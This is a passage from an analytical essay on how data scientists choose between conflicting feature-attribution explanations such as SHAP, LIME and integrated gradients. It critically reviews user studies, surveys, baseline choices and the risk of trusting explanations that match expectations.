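Six methods make 15 pairs. Each participant saw five pairs, which gives 125 responses, or about eight per pair. The responses seem to have been spread unevenly, since Krishna and colleagues left pairs with four or fewer responses out of their chart of participants' choices.

### One colour key for six methods

The bars for every method used the same key, with blue for features that contributed positively to the predicted class and red for those that contributed negatively. This reading suits KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, as long as the contributions are understood as relative to a baseline, but it doesn't suit the gradient or SmoothGrad, whose scores are slopes.

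The key can make compatible explanations appear to conflict. Suppose the model's risk score falls by 0.1 for every extra year of age, and a defendant is 22 while the average defendant is 35. The gradient for age is −0.1, a red bar. KernelSHAP, measuring from the average defendant, gives −0.1 × (22 − 35) = +1.3, a blue bar. Going by the key, a participant would read the red bar as his age counting against a high-risk rating and the blue bar as his age counting towards one. But the gradient means only that he would score lower if he were older, which is compatible with his youth having raised his score. Nobody can tell how many of the disagreements that participants reported were of this kind, but the gradient or SmoothGrad appeared in nine of the 15 pairs.

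Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only when the two methods share a baseline, a way of handling absent features, and the other components of the calculation. The explanations here would have passed the first checks in their protocol, on model output and granularity, because they all scored the same seven features for one prediction. The next check is how each method treats absent features, which participants could not have learned from the one-line descriptions. They also could not rerun a method with other settings or test an explanation against the model.

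Participants did not learn what the explanation was for. Relying on it could mean using it to tell the defendant why he received his rating, to check the model for racial bias, or to find a bug, so participants who wanted to choose an explanation based on the question it answers had to make up the question themselves.

### How much conflict they saw

Participants judged that the two explanations mostly disagreed in 50 per cent of the responses and completely disagreed in 18 per cent, a total of 68 per cent. They chose "mostly agree" in 28 per cent and "completely agree" in 4 per cent. Their judgements divided the methods in the same way as the measurements had. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, while everyone who compared it with integrated gradients saw disagreement.

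The 68 per cent is not an estimate of how often these methods conflict, because Krishna and colleagues chose which defendants to show, and it is unclear how. In the main text, they stress how much the explanations in the prompts disagree. But according to the appendix, for each pair of methods they searched the whole dataset for the defendant on whom the two had the *highest* rank correlation, which would pick the mildest conflict.

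The appendix is hard to reconcile with what participants saw. The dataset has 4,937 defendants, and seven features can be arranged in only 5,040 orders, so two unrelated methods would probably rank the features almost identically for at least one defendant. A search for the highest correlation would find that defendant. Methods that systematically oppose each other might not produce such a match, but most pairs are very unlikely to be opposed in this way. The appendix may misstate the selection rule, or the orders may have matched closely and participants were reacting to the direction and length of the bars, which rank correlation ignores. The second explanation is plausible because most interviewees looked at signs. If the prompts were the mildest cases, participants saw less conflict than a typical defendant would have produced, and if the prompts were the harshest cases, they saw more.

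### What they chose

Participants picked KernelSHAP 66.7 per cent of the time and gradient times input 7.0 per cent of the time. They answered "it depends" in 38 per cent of cases. These figures add up to more than 100 per cent because they are shares of different totals. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Published figure | Share of what | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
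| 68% saw mostly or complete disagreement | All responses | 85 of 125 |
| 38% answered "it depends" | Responses that reported any disagreement | 46 of 120 |
| 66.7% chose KernelSHAP | Such responses in which KernelSHAP was one of the two methods | 28 of 42 |
| 7.0% chose gradient times input | Such responses in which gradient times input was one of the two | 3 of 43 |
| 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know | People who meet disagreement in their work | 12 of 14 |

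If 38 per cent of the responses were "it depends", data scientists chose one of the two methods in the other 62 per cent, so they would choose an average method in about 31 per cent of its comparisons. They chose KernelSHAP at more than twice that rate and gradient times input at less than a quarter of it.

Roughly 35 of the 120 responses about which explanation to rely on came from participants who said the two explanations mostly agreed but still had to answer the question. For example, everyone saw agreement between the gradient and SmoothGrad, and those who chose a method all chose SmoothGrad.

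The attribution bars alone are unlikely to explain why participants chose gradient times input so rarely. On the COMPAS network, it agreed strongly with integrated gradients on every metric, so participants who judged by the bars should have chosen the two methods about equally often. But integrated gradients was among the four most popular methods, and the published percentages imply that participants chose it at least seven times and gradient times input three times. The comparison isn't exact, because each pair of methods was shown with a different defendant. However, one participant justified choosing integrated gradients by citing its paper, which showed improvements over gradient times input.

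KernelSHAP's lead fits what participants said about their own work. In the final questionnaire, nine of 19 said they preferred both LIME and SHAP, and another three preferred LIME alone. They described these methods as widely applicable, easy to understand and easy to implement. Sixteen of the 19 worked with tabular data, which may also have contributed to KernelSHAP's lead.

These rates are calculated per response, and one person could give several. A participant who always chose KernelSHAP would have seen it in one or two of her five prompts, so she would count once or twice. About a quarter of the responses came from the six participants who were not practitioners or had never used explanation methods at work, and who can't tell us much about practice.

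### The reasons they gave

Krishna and colleagues sorted the written reasons into three themes, which cover 88 per cent of them.

The most common reason for choosing one explanation over the other, at 33 per cent, was that one method is inherently better because of its theory, stability or publication date. One participant saw no reason to believe that the gradient holds anywhere except very close to the input, which accurately describes what a gradient measures. Others reasoned that newer papers are better, but this rule does not help in choosing between KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, which all date from 2017.

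Another 32 per cent of the reasons were based on intuition about the features. Participants thought that earlier crimes and time in jail ought to matter, or that the seven features were unlikely to all push in the same direction. One preferred the gradient because it gave positive scores to features that seemed relevant for predicting reoffending, including whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. That would be sensible for a model that predicts reoffending, but this network was predicting COMPAS's rating, which is produced before anyone can know whether a defendant will reoffend.

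The remaining theme, at 23 per cent, was that LIME and SHAP are the methods for tabular data, and participants commonly gave this as their only reason. The convention makes some sense for tree-based models, which are common on tabular data and have no gradients, but the model here was a neural network, which all six methods could explain. Han and colleagues instead base their selection rule on the type of each feature. COMPAS includes continuous features such as age, binary ones such as sex, and race, which has six possible values. They consider none of the methods suitable for a feature of that last type.

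The mix of reasons varied a good deal depending on which method people kept. The number of choices in this table is the smallest that fits the published percentages, so the true number may be higher.

| Method kept | Choices | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 28 | Better for tabular data (36%), more familiar (25%), a better method overall (14%) |
| LIME | 13 | Better for tabular data (54%), more familiar or easier to interpret (15%) |
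| SmoothGrad | 12 | The explanation shown (58%), a newer or better paper (33%) |
| Integrated gradients | 7 | A better paper (86%) |

Participants who chose SmoothGrad mostly cited the explanation they were shown. For the other three methods, most of the reasons didn't depend on the attributions shown. For example, a participant who chose KernelSHAP because the data was tabular could have made that choice before seeing the prompt.

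The 86 per cent for integrated gradients may be partly due to how the study introduced the method. The line describing it gave its pedigree, two axioms that it satisfies, and little else. Participants then cited its rigour, and one mentioned the axioms. Some may have already known the paper, but those who didn't had just read a short, favourable description of the method.

### Academics and industry participants

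The journal version also reports the reasons separately for the two groups.

| Reason | Everyone | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory or date of the paper | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Matches intuition | 32% | 40% | 26% |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% | 7.5% | 26% |

Industry participants relied more on reputation and convention, and academics more on what they expected to see. When explanations disagreed, industry participants chose KernelSHAP about 80 per cent of the time when it was available, and academics about 60 per cent. Industry participants always preferred it to the gradient, whereas academics were split between choosing KernelSHAP and choosing neither. When shown LIME and integrated gradients, academics chose neither, and half of the industry participants chose LIME.

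However, each pair received eight responses, about four from each group, so "always" means about four people and "half" means about two. The differences in reasons are based on more answers, but still from only 12 or 13 people in each group.

The table is also inconsistent. The figures for everyone should be averages of the two groups, weighted by how many reasons each group gave. The overall figures for theory and intuition fit if industry participants gave about half of the reasons, as one would expect, but the figure for tabular data fits only if they gave more than 80 per cent. If each group gave half of the reasons, the overall figure for tabular data would be about 17 per cent instead of 23.

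One possible cause is that the themes overlap, so the researchers could have put the same answer in different themes when they sorted the answers again. An academic who thought that SmoothGrad applies mainly to images rather than tabular tasks appears under theory, though the remark is about tabular data. Another who called LIME and SHAP "more well motivated" and suited to tabular data appears under tabular data, but would fit theory equally well. A participant who chose SmoothGrad because the gradient is unstable appears among those who judged by the explanation shown. The distinction between reputation and data type is therefore loose, and differences of five or ten points between themes mean little.

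### Six ways of saying "it depends"

In the charts of choices for each pair, Krishna and colleagues label the third option "neither". The written answers show that people used it for several other purposes. The appendix lists six grounds, each with an example:

- **More information.** One participant wanted to see the model's final prediction and the feature values. The introduction had already stated the prediction.
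- **Neither explanation.** One found no compelling reason to choose, because neither of the two fitted their intuition.
- **Uncertainty.** One was not sure which method was more trustworthy.
- **An expert.** One would ask someone who knows the subject.
- **Both explanations.** One would combine them, accepting that time in jail and race both pushed the prediction down and treating age with suspicion.
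- **The use case.** One wrote that the methods have different interpretations, so the choice depends on the purpose.

The 38 per cent includes people who rejected both explanations, people who accepted both, people who had no idea what to do, and people who had a definite plan, so it does not measure caution or sophistication. The appendix does not give the number of answers for each reason, so the figure cannot be broken down.

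Of the six answers, only the one about the use case includes the advice to choose an explanation based on the question being asked. Its writer distinguished between "comparing my explanation to some baseline individual state" and wanting to know how the model behaves immediately around the input. In the credit example, the first would explain where the applicant's 14 points came from, and the second would show what a little more savings would do. The writer made this distinction without help from the prompt, which presented both sets of bars as contributions to the predicted class.

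When asked in the final questionnaire which methods they prefer, one participant chose LIME because the others don't necessarily capture "what I actually want to know about the local behavior". This person picked a method to suit a question they had in mind, although SmoothGrad also describes behaviour around the input. The remark about the gradient holding only very locally shows the same kind of knowledge, used to reject a method outright. The researchers selected these quotations as representative, so the quotations show that such reasoning occurred but not how common it was.

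### Where the 86 per cent comes from

After the five prompts, the 14 participants who said that they observe disagreements in their own work described how they resolve them:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rules of thumb | 50% | 7 |
| Unsure, or no way of resolving it | 36% | 5 |
| A measure of faithfulness | 14% | 2 |

The 86 per cent is the sum of the first two rows, or 12 of the 14 people. In their conclusion, Krishna and colleagues call it a share of "our online user study responses", which is easy to mistake for a share of all 25 participants or of the 125 responses to the prompts. The 12 people are 63 per cent of the 19 who answered the questions about disagreement at work. Even if the 14 had been a random sample of data scientists who encounter disagreement, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 86 per cent would run from about 60 to 96 per cent.

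Adding the two rows together also hides the difference between the seven people who had a way of choosing and the five who did not. Some of the five wrote that they hoped the research community or the study's researchers could help them find an answer. People without a method may be more open to advice than those with a favourite method, who might see nothing to fix.

The researchers call the seven answers "arbitrary," but the rules of thumb in them vary widely. They include ease of implementation, well-documented software packages, ease of understanding, date of publication, and how well theory supports the method. Good documentation is not evidence that an explanation is correct, though it does make a data scientist less likely to run the method wrongly. A careful person might choose a method for its theoretical support, provided she knows what the theory guarantees. One respondent wrote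 that such disagreements are resolved by "data scientists picking their favorite algorithm," which could describe the respondent's own practice or that of colleagues.

A data scientist who always uses one method, such as SHAP, avoids conflicts between methods but can still get conflicting explanations from two candidate models. In Thackshanaramana's comparison of equivalent models, at least one of SHAP's top three features differed in 76.8 per cent of the pairs. Sampling noise was not the cause, because repeating SHAP ten times on one tree-based model and one input gave identical scores.

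The two people who would measure faithfulness come closest to what many researchers would consider a principled answer. One would assess methods for specific properties such as faithfulness, and the other "might try" some metric. Neither named a metric, and the choice matters because a test that sets features to zero favours different methods from one that adds noise.

People answered the questions about their daily work right after five prompts that asked them to choose between two conflicting explanations. Someone who had just given a rule of thumb several times would be likely to report using one at work. Answers collected before the prompts, or records of what people did on a real project, might have differed.

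*Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), a study of explanations for text summarisation, reports that when explanations conflict, "experts use arbitrary heuristics", and concludes that the field needs systematic methods. Citations tend to leave out details about the 14 respondents. They had all used explanation methods in their work, but may well have included graduate students, and only half of them described a heuristic.

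Krishna and colleagues suggest in their abstract that practitioners "may be relying on misleading explanations when making consequential decisions". Their online study has no direct evidence on this. They recorded which explanation participants kept and why, but did not check whether it was less accurate than the one rejected. The most popular choice, KernelSHAP, gave exact Shapley values, free of sampling error, because there were only seven features and the researchers could run it on all 128 ways of switching them on and off. Participants who kept KernelSHAP out of habit therefore kept correct Shapley values. Whether those values misled them depends on what they would have used them for, which the researchers did not ask.

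## Choosing the familiar method

The online study showed participants two explanations. But a data scientist at work who installs the library she knows, runs its standard function with the default settings and pastes the chart into her report has chosen a method out of familiarity, before she could notice any disagreement. If she later runs a second method, it only checks a choice she has already made.

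### The reasons people give

The fullest evidence on how people pick a method is a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, part of a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They asked 43 people about a recent project that involved explanations. The main results exclude nine who had used only inherently interpretable models, which people can read without a separate explanation method. Of the other 34, 24 worked in academia and six in industry, so the results mostly describe researchers.

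One question asked respondents why they used their specific method rather than others in the class they had chosen. They could give several answers. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Reason | The 34 who used explanation methods | The nine who used only interpretable models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to implement, or well documented | 52.9% (18) | 55.6% (5) |
| Popular | 47.1% (16) | 44.4% (4) |
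| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 29.4% (10) | 66.7% (6) |
| User-friendly interface for the end user | 23.5% (8) | 33.3% (3) |

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that ease of implementation drives the choice "over rigor", but the table shows only that more respondents cited ease than rigorous research. The 34 respondents gave about one and a half answers each, so some of the ten who cited rigorous research may also have cited ease, and nobody had to rank the two. The sample is also small. If it were random, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 37 to 69 per cent for ease and 17 to 46 per cent for rigour.

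None of the survey's four answers is that the method suited the question. A respondent who picked integrated gradients to make a comparison with a particular baseline would have had no obvious answer to choose, so the survey can't show how rare that reasoning is. The wording also leaves out the earlier choice of a class of explanation. Nine of the 34 had used counterfactual explanations, which look for a small change to the input that would alter the prediction, and they may well have chosen that class because of what they wanted to know.

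Popularity is an odd reason to give when respondents' choices varied so much. The 24 respondents (70.6 per cent) who had used feature attribution made 24 mentions of specific techniques, spread over 16 techniques, so even the most common had at most nine mentions. "Popular" presumably means popular in one's own part of the field, and Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that some of the spread may reflect real differences between tasks. The mentions also average about one technique per person, whereas 22 of the 25 interviewees in Krishna and colleagues' study said they almost always use several methods. However, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked about a single project, while Krishna and colleagues asked about general habits.

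Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked how people had checked that their explanations were correct. Of the 34 respondents, 15 compared them with expert knowledge, 13 ran sanity checks suited to the problem, 12 used a quantitative metric and four ran a user study. Eight did not check correctness. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and three were not sure. The reported checks do not include running a second attribution method, though respondents may have counted that as a sanity check.

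When asked about difficulties, 15 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, nine were unclear on how to set the method's parameters, and eight did not know which method to choose. Only four had failed to find an easy off-the-shelf implementation. Someone who doesn't know how to set a parameter will probably leave it at the library's default, which for an attribution method can mean accepting a baseline or neighbourhood they never considered.

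Twenty-six of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer, and Moshkovitz and colleagues also note that earlier work found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. These answers are therefore poor evidence that the familiar method was a good choice.

### One method per project

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. SHAP appeared in 94 per cent of them, LIME in 13 per cent, and both in 7 per cent. Roughly 168 of the papers therefore reported only one of the two methods, so their readers could not see whether SHAP and LIME disagreed. Some of the researchers may have tried the other method and left it out, which would not show up in a review of published papers. The review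 also did not record why researchers chose SHAP.

The preference is not new, and it extends beyond research. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 30 people at some 20 organisations on how they used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported on 118 firms, three quarters of which used AI. Of the firms using AI, 81 per cent used some explainability method, most often feature importance (72 per cent) and SHAP (64 per cent).

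More than half of the firms used three or more methods, but those methods did not necessarily give competing explanations of the same prediction. The Bank of England describes feature importance as a general ranking of a model's features, so a firm that combines it with SHAP has one account of the model and one of each prediction. These accounts may be hard to reconcile. Different teams within a firm may also use different methods without comparing the results.

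Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployed uses of explanations and the criterion by which each organisation judged them. Six of the eight used feature attribution, and three of those six used completeness as the criterion, the adding-up property that Shapley values have by construction and LIME's scores in general lack. A team that compares SHAP with LIME on completeness has therefore chosen SHAP before running either method. The team also learns nothing about SHAP, because its scores add up whether the baseline is chosen well or badly.

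Applied papers vary in how much they say about their choice of attribution method. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), which scores job advertisements for the risk of labour exploitation, is typical of those that say little. It justifies SHAP by the need for transparency, then picks the algorithm by type of model, using LinearExplainer for logistic regression and TreeExplainer for random forests and boosted trees. The two algorithms treat absent features differently, so choosing the most accurate model may also determine what the SHAP values measure.

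*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under the EU's data-protection law, is unusual in tabulating its reasons for choosing a method. It uses SHAP for single predictions because the method gives local information, is state of the art and is "very often used". Popularity is a fair reason in a study of how people react to explanations they are likely to meet, but a weaker one for a bank or a hospital, which has to act on the explanation.

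*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), whose method takes explanations as its input, gives the fullest justification among these papers. It chooses Shapley values for their theoretical properties and argues that LIME is unstable, requires the user to set the number of features in advance, and takes longer to compute than model-specific SHAP algorithms. An appendix repeats one experiment with LIME and finds SHAP more stable, which is a sensible use of a second method as a check. Still, the reasons all concern how well the method runs rather than any difference in what LIME and SHAP measure.

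Even reasons of this kind can be unreliable. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2023) states the opposite about speed, that LIME is much faster than SHAP, especially with tree-based models. The two papers most likely refer to different algorithms. KernelSHAP has to query the model repeatedly, while TreeSHAP, the algorithm behind TreeExplainer, computes the attributions from the tree's structure. Both are called SHAP, so "SHAP is slow" and "SHAP is fast" can each be true of one of them. The 2023 paper also counted GitHub stars, a kind of public bookmark for software, for ten explanation methods and found that SHAP and LIME had the most. A star shows interest, but not whether the person ran the code, on what model, or with which settings.

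*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers new to the subject, describes LIME as addressing "the same patient-level question as SHAP" by a different approach. If the two did address the same question, a conflict between them would mean that one was wrong, and a researcher who trusted SHAP more would be right to keep SHAP.

### SHAP and LIME for tabular data

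In the study by Krishna and colleagues, the main reason participants gave for keeping SHAP or LIME was the rule that these are the methods for tabular data. The rule is sound for one large family of models, those built from decision trees. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no splits and returns a fixed number for the group it lands in. A small change in a feature either leaves the output the same or makes it jump, so the slope is zero everywhere except at the splits, where it doesn't exist. The same is true of random forests and boosted trees, which add up many such trees.

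Suppose a tree model gives our loan applicant ten points for having at least one year in the job and four for having at least 1.5 thousand in savings. She has three years in the job and two thousand in savings, so she scores 14. The gradient is (0, 0), and so are SmoothGrad and gradient times input, which average or multiply zeros. Integrated gradients from the baseline (0, 0) also returns (0, 0), even though her score is 14 points above the baseline's, because it adds up slopes that are zero on either side of each jump and misses the jumps themselves. Shapley values from the same baseline are (10, 4).

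A data scientist with a tree model should set gradient-based methods aside because of the model; tabular data only suggests that the model may be a tree. In British finance that guess would often be correct, since gradient boosting accounted for 32 per cent of reported AI uses in 2024 and transformers for 10 per cent, according to the Bank of England's survey. Someone there who always uses SHAP on tables of customer records will often be right, but will have little occasion to learn that the choice depends on the model.

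Even for trees, the rule doesn't say whether to use SHAP or LIME, or which data to compare with. TreeSHAP has the advantage that it is fast and uses no random sampling, so its scores don't change from run to run. TreeExplainer compares with the background data the user passes in or, if she passes in none, with the training records stored in the tree. Han and colleagues' rule, which selects a method by feature type, leads instead to C-LIME for continuous features, because the other methods it allows need gradients and so don't give usable results on a tree.

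The rule doesn't help a practitioner choose between KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on a neural network, since the two methods returned the same scores in the credit example whenever they had the same baseline. In practice their baselines often differ. KernelSHAP requires the user to supply background data, commonly a sample of training records, while Captum, a widely used library for explaining neural networks, defaults to a baseline of zeros. With a typical applicant of five years and five thousand as background, KernelSHAP gives (0, −6). Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives (10, 4). A data scientist who keeps KernelSHAP here "because the data is tabular" has mistaken a difference in baselines for a difference in methods. If she had swapped the baselines, each method would have returned the other's scores.

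Even with matching baselines, the two methods can divide the credit for a joint effect differently among features, and the layout of the data has no bearing on that either. Access to the model can be a valid reason to choose one method over the other, since a supplier may not expose the gradients that integrated gradients needs.

Practitioners also use methods such as SHAP on text. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who work on text, where the models are usually neural networks. All 15 had used perturbation-based methods such as SHAP, and six had used gradient-based ones. Only four thought that their methods met their goals. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), all 26 doctors and policy researchers had used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 12 had also used gradient-based ones. If people choose SHAP for text as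 well as for tables, they probably don't choose it because their data is tabular.

One organisation interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues did vary its method with the model. It uses Shapley values to explain credit-risk models, mostly on tabular data, and integrated gradients to explain language models that flag malicious reviews.

### What familiarity is worth

One good reason for a team to stay with the same method is that it can compare results over time. Some of the data scientists in the study by Bhatt and colleagues were watching for drift, a change in the data after a model goes into use, and wanted to know which of the drifting features influenced the model most. If they switched from SHAP to LIME between quarters, a new feature might top the list only because the method changed.

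People also learn where a method fails by using it for a long time. The healthcare guide warns that LIME's short lists can omit clinically relevant factors. An unfamiliar method has weaknesses too, and the team would have to discover them. But this defence holds only if people look for the known failures, and eight of the 34 respondents to the 2026 survey had not evaluated correctness.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that colleagues can read the familiar output. Some cases support it. At the credit-risk organisation, for example, risk analysts review the Shapley values before a model goes live, to see whether it relies on the features a person would use. But in the 2026 survey, 15 of the 34 respondents found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. In *More Questions than Answers?* (2024), a team built SHAP and LIME into a tool that highlights words in source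 code for cyber-security analysts, and the analysts struggled to understand the highlights. *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026) asked ten software researchers to rate the two methods. LIME scored higher on trustworthiness (3.40 against 3.10) and SHAP slightly higher on informativeness (3.50 against 3.30). One of the ten called the SHAP plot "much more confusing" for people without machine-learning expertise, yet thought that SHAP's highlighted text gave the better insight. Ten people are too few to draw a firm conclusion from, but their ratings don't support the idea that SHAP, the more popular method, is easier to read.

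The drawback is that the team adopts the method's question without deciding to. The credit-risk organisation turns Shapley values into percentages, so an explanation reads something like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". For our applicant and the original credit model, that format would attribute 71 per cent of the decision to her job if the baseline is zero, and 100 per cent to her savings if the baseline is the applicant with five years and five thousand. A customer-support worker could easily read out either explanation, but neither mentions a comparison. Whoever set up the software, or kept its default settings, has chosen which one she hears.

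The business papers contain a larger mistake of the same kind. Wang and colleagues judged that 42.5 per cent of them used SHAP or LIME scores as evidence about the world, such as what customers prefer, when the scores describe only what a model does with its inputs. In leading journals the share was 16.1 per cent. In the 2026 survey, 20 of the 34 respondents also wanted to understand patterns in data, so the familiar tool may have been the wrong one for some of them.

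For many other questions, a team could keep the tool and change only the comparison. SHAP run against a typical applicant shows why our applicant scored lower than most. Run against a copy of her with another thousand in savings, it returns (0, −2), meaning that the missing thousand lowers her score by two points, as the gradient also shows. The charts and the library stay the same, and so do most of the known failures. But the team would need to know that it can choose the comparison, and nine of the 34 respondents said it was unclear to them how to choose a method's parameters.

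## Choosing the explanation that matches expectations

A data scientist who doesn't prefer either method can choose between two conflicting explanations by asking which one makes more sense. In the online study by Krishna and colleagues, 32 per cent of the written reasons appealed to intuition about the features, and 15 of the 34 respondents to the 2026 survey had checked explanations against expert knowledge. This habit can confuse whether a feature matters in the world with whether a particular model uses it. For example, people with many earlier offences may reoffend more often, but a model that predicts reoffending may not use the number of earlier offences. An explanation describes only the model, so a correct one can look absurd to someone who knows the subject.

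### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They warn that a judge could read a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending and believe that the model reasoned that way. They add that even experts tend to trust explanations too much, citing a study by Kaur and colleagues.

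Their argument is too strict for people who know something about a model without understanding all of it. Suppose a bank trained the credit model under a constraint that more savings can never lower the score. A negative gradient for savings would then reveal an error in the calculation. A negative contribution could still be correct, as it was when integrated gradients gave savings −6 with the better-off applicant as the baseline. Analysts can fairly use domain knowledge to check an explanation when that knowledge is about the model itself and they apply it to what the method measures.

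Knowledge about the world is a weaker check. It supports a claim about the model only if the model predicts well and could not have predicted well in some other way. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) looked for other ways to predict well on 23 tabular datasets. On each dataset, they trained a standard random forest, found its most important feature by average SHAP value, and let an automated tool search for other models for an hour. On about a third of the datasets, the forest's top feature stayed in the top three in every model that was more accurate than the forest. On a similar share, it fell out of the top three in almost all of the more accurate models. Some of these changes in ranking may be sampling error, because the SHAP values came from only 100 test cases. Still, an expert who knows which feature is the best predictor often cannot infer that an accurate model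 relies on it. Sharma and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to redundancy, where several features carry the same information.

Expert knowledge can also be used to test the model. The risk analysts at the credit organisation in the previous section did this when they reviewed Shapley values before a launch, assuming that the explanations were faithful and checking whether the model was sensible. An analyst who rejects an explanation as implausible is instead assuming that the model is sensible and questioning the explanation. A mismatch with expert knowledge could come from either the model or the explanation, so one comparison cannot test both.

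### What an expectation is worth

An invented example shows how far an expectation should count. An analyst is auditing a model that predicts reoffending. Before she runs any explanation method, she is 80 per cent sure that the model relies on prior offences and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it relies on race instead. Method A then ranks prior offences first, and method B ranks race first. Suppose that A is right with probability a and B with probability b, whichever feature the model uses, and that their errors are independent. Bayes' rule gives

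odds of offences against race = (0.8 / 0.2) × [a(1 − b)] / [(1 − a)b]

The top of the second fraction is the probability that A is right and B wrong, which must have happened if the model uses offences. The bottom is the probability that B is right and A wrong.

| A is right | B is right | Odds of offences against race | Probability that the model uses offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 4 × 0.21 / 0.21 = 4 | 80% |
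| 60% | 90% | 4 × 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.67 | 40% |

Suppose a practitioner is 80 per cent sure of her view of a model before she runs two equally reliable attribution methods, and A supports that view while B contradicts it. The results cancel out, so she is still 80 per cent sure. A is the better bet, but only because of what she already believed. It would be a mistake to discard B and then count A as evidence. That would raise her confidence to about 90 per cent, and she would report that an explanation method had confirmed her view when the two results together gave her no new information.

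If A is right 60 per cent of the time and B 90 per cent, A has a 40 per cent chance of being right here and B has 60 per cent, so B is the better choice. But her expectation is strong enough that if A is right 70 per cent of the time, B has to be right just over 90 per cent of the time before she should side with it.

When two equally reliable methods disagree, the disagreement favours neither, even if they tend to fail together, because "A right, B wrong" is still as likely as the reverse. In the second case, a tendency to fail together would lower the probability to below 40 per cent.

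The calculation assumes that both methods measure the same thing. If A measures contributions relative to an average defendant and B measures slopes, both can be right, and the formula can't help the analyst choose between them. She also needs to know how reliable each method is on this model, and she can't look that up. Researchers assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and their conclusions vary with the task and the model.

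### What an auditor throws away

Now suppose that the analyst audits 100 such models, of which 20 rely on race, and that both methods are right 70 per cent of the time. She could follow any of three rules:

| Rule | Flagged, of the 20 that use race | Wrongly flagged, of the 80 that use offences |
|---|---|---|
| Run both methods and keep the explanation that fits expectations | 10 | 7 |
| Run one method and believe it | 14 | 24 |
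| Run both and investigate if either ranks race first | 18 | 41 |

Keeping the expected explanation leads to the fewest mistakes overall, about 17 compared with 30 and 43 under the other two rules, so it is reasonable for someone who minds both kinds of mistake equally. An auditor usually minds misses more, because a miss leaves a discriminatory model in use, while a false alarm leads only to some extra checking. If she keeps the expected explanation, she finds fewer of the models that use race than if she had run only one method. For about eight of the ten she misses, one of her two explanations ranked race first and she rejected it as implausible.

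A spurious shortcut can go undetected in the same way. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues with a deliberately bad classifier, which told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Significantly fewer people trusted the classifier after they had seen an explanation that exposed the problem. Snow is a poor reason to call an animal a wolf, so someone who also had an explanation highlighting the animal's face might well have chosen that explanation and continued to trust the classifier.

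Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how much trust depends on which features an explanation mentions. They asked 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most often chose to leave out race and gender, and to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then used the records of about 32,000 defendants to build a classifier that relied on race and gender and left out the other two. It got 83 per cent of held-out cases right. They wrote the classifier as readable if-then rules and produced three summaries of it in the same form.

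Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test. Each saw one version and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and failure to appear | Match with the classifier's predictions | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with both pairs of features | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
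| Summary with neither pair | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary with only the wanted pair | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the 9.1 per cent is probably one person in 11. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most misleading summary increased trust by a factor of 9.8, but if one more person had trusted the classifier itself, the factor would have been about five. The gap between the versions that mention race and those that don't is much too large for one or two people to account for. The reasons people wrote down were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared.

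All three summaries matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, so measuring that match would not have helped. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match a model on every prediction and still use the wrong feature. In their example, two features always have equal values, the model uses one, and the explanation uses the other. In the bail data, other facts about a defendant apparently correlated closely enough with race and gender to stand in for them.

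The study is limited as evidence about attributions because its summaries describe a whole model instead of scoring the features of one prediction, the researchers designed them to mislead, and no participant saw two at once. It does show that people with some legal knowledge accepted a model they would otherwise have rejected because they saw a list of sensible features. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), a newer crowdsourcing experiment, tested whether extra material in an explanation, such as histograms and profiles of similar candidates, could persuade people that a biased model of bar-exam results was fair and useful. It concluded that such material leads to unjustified support.

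### Whether people notice a wrong explanation

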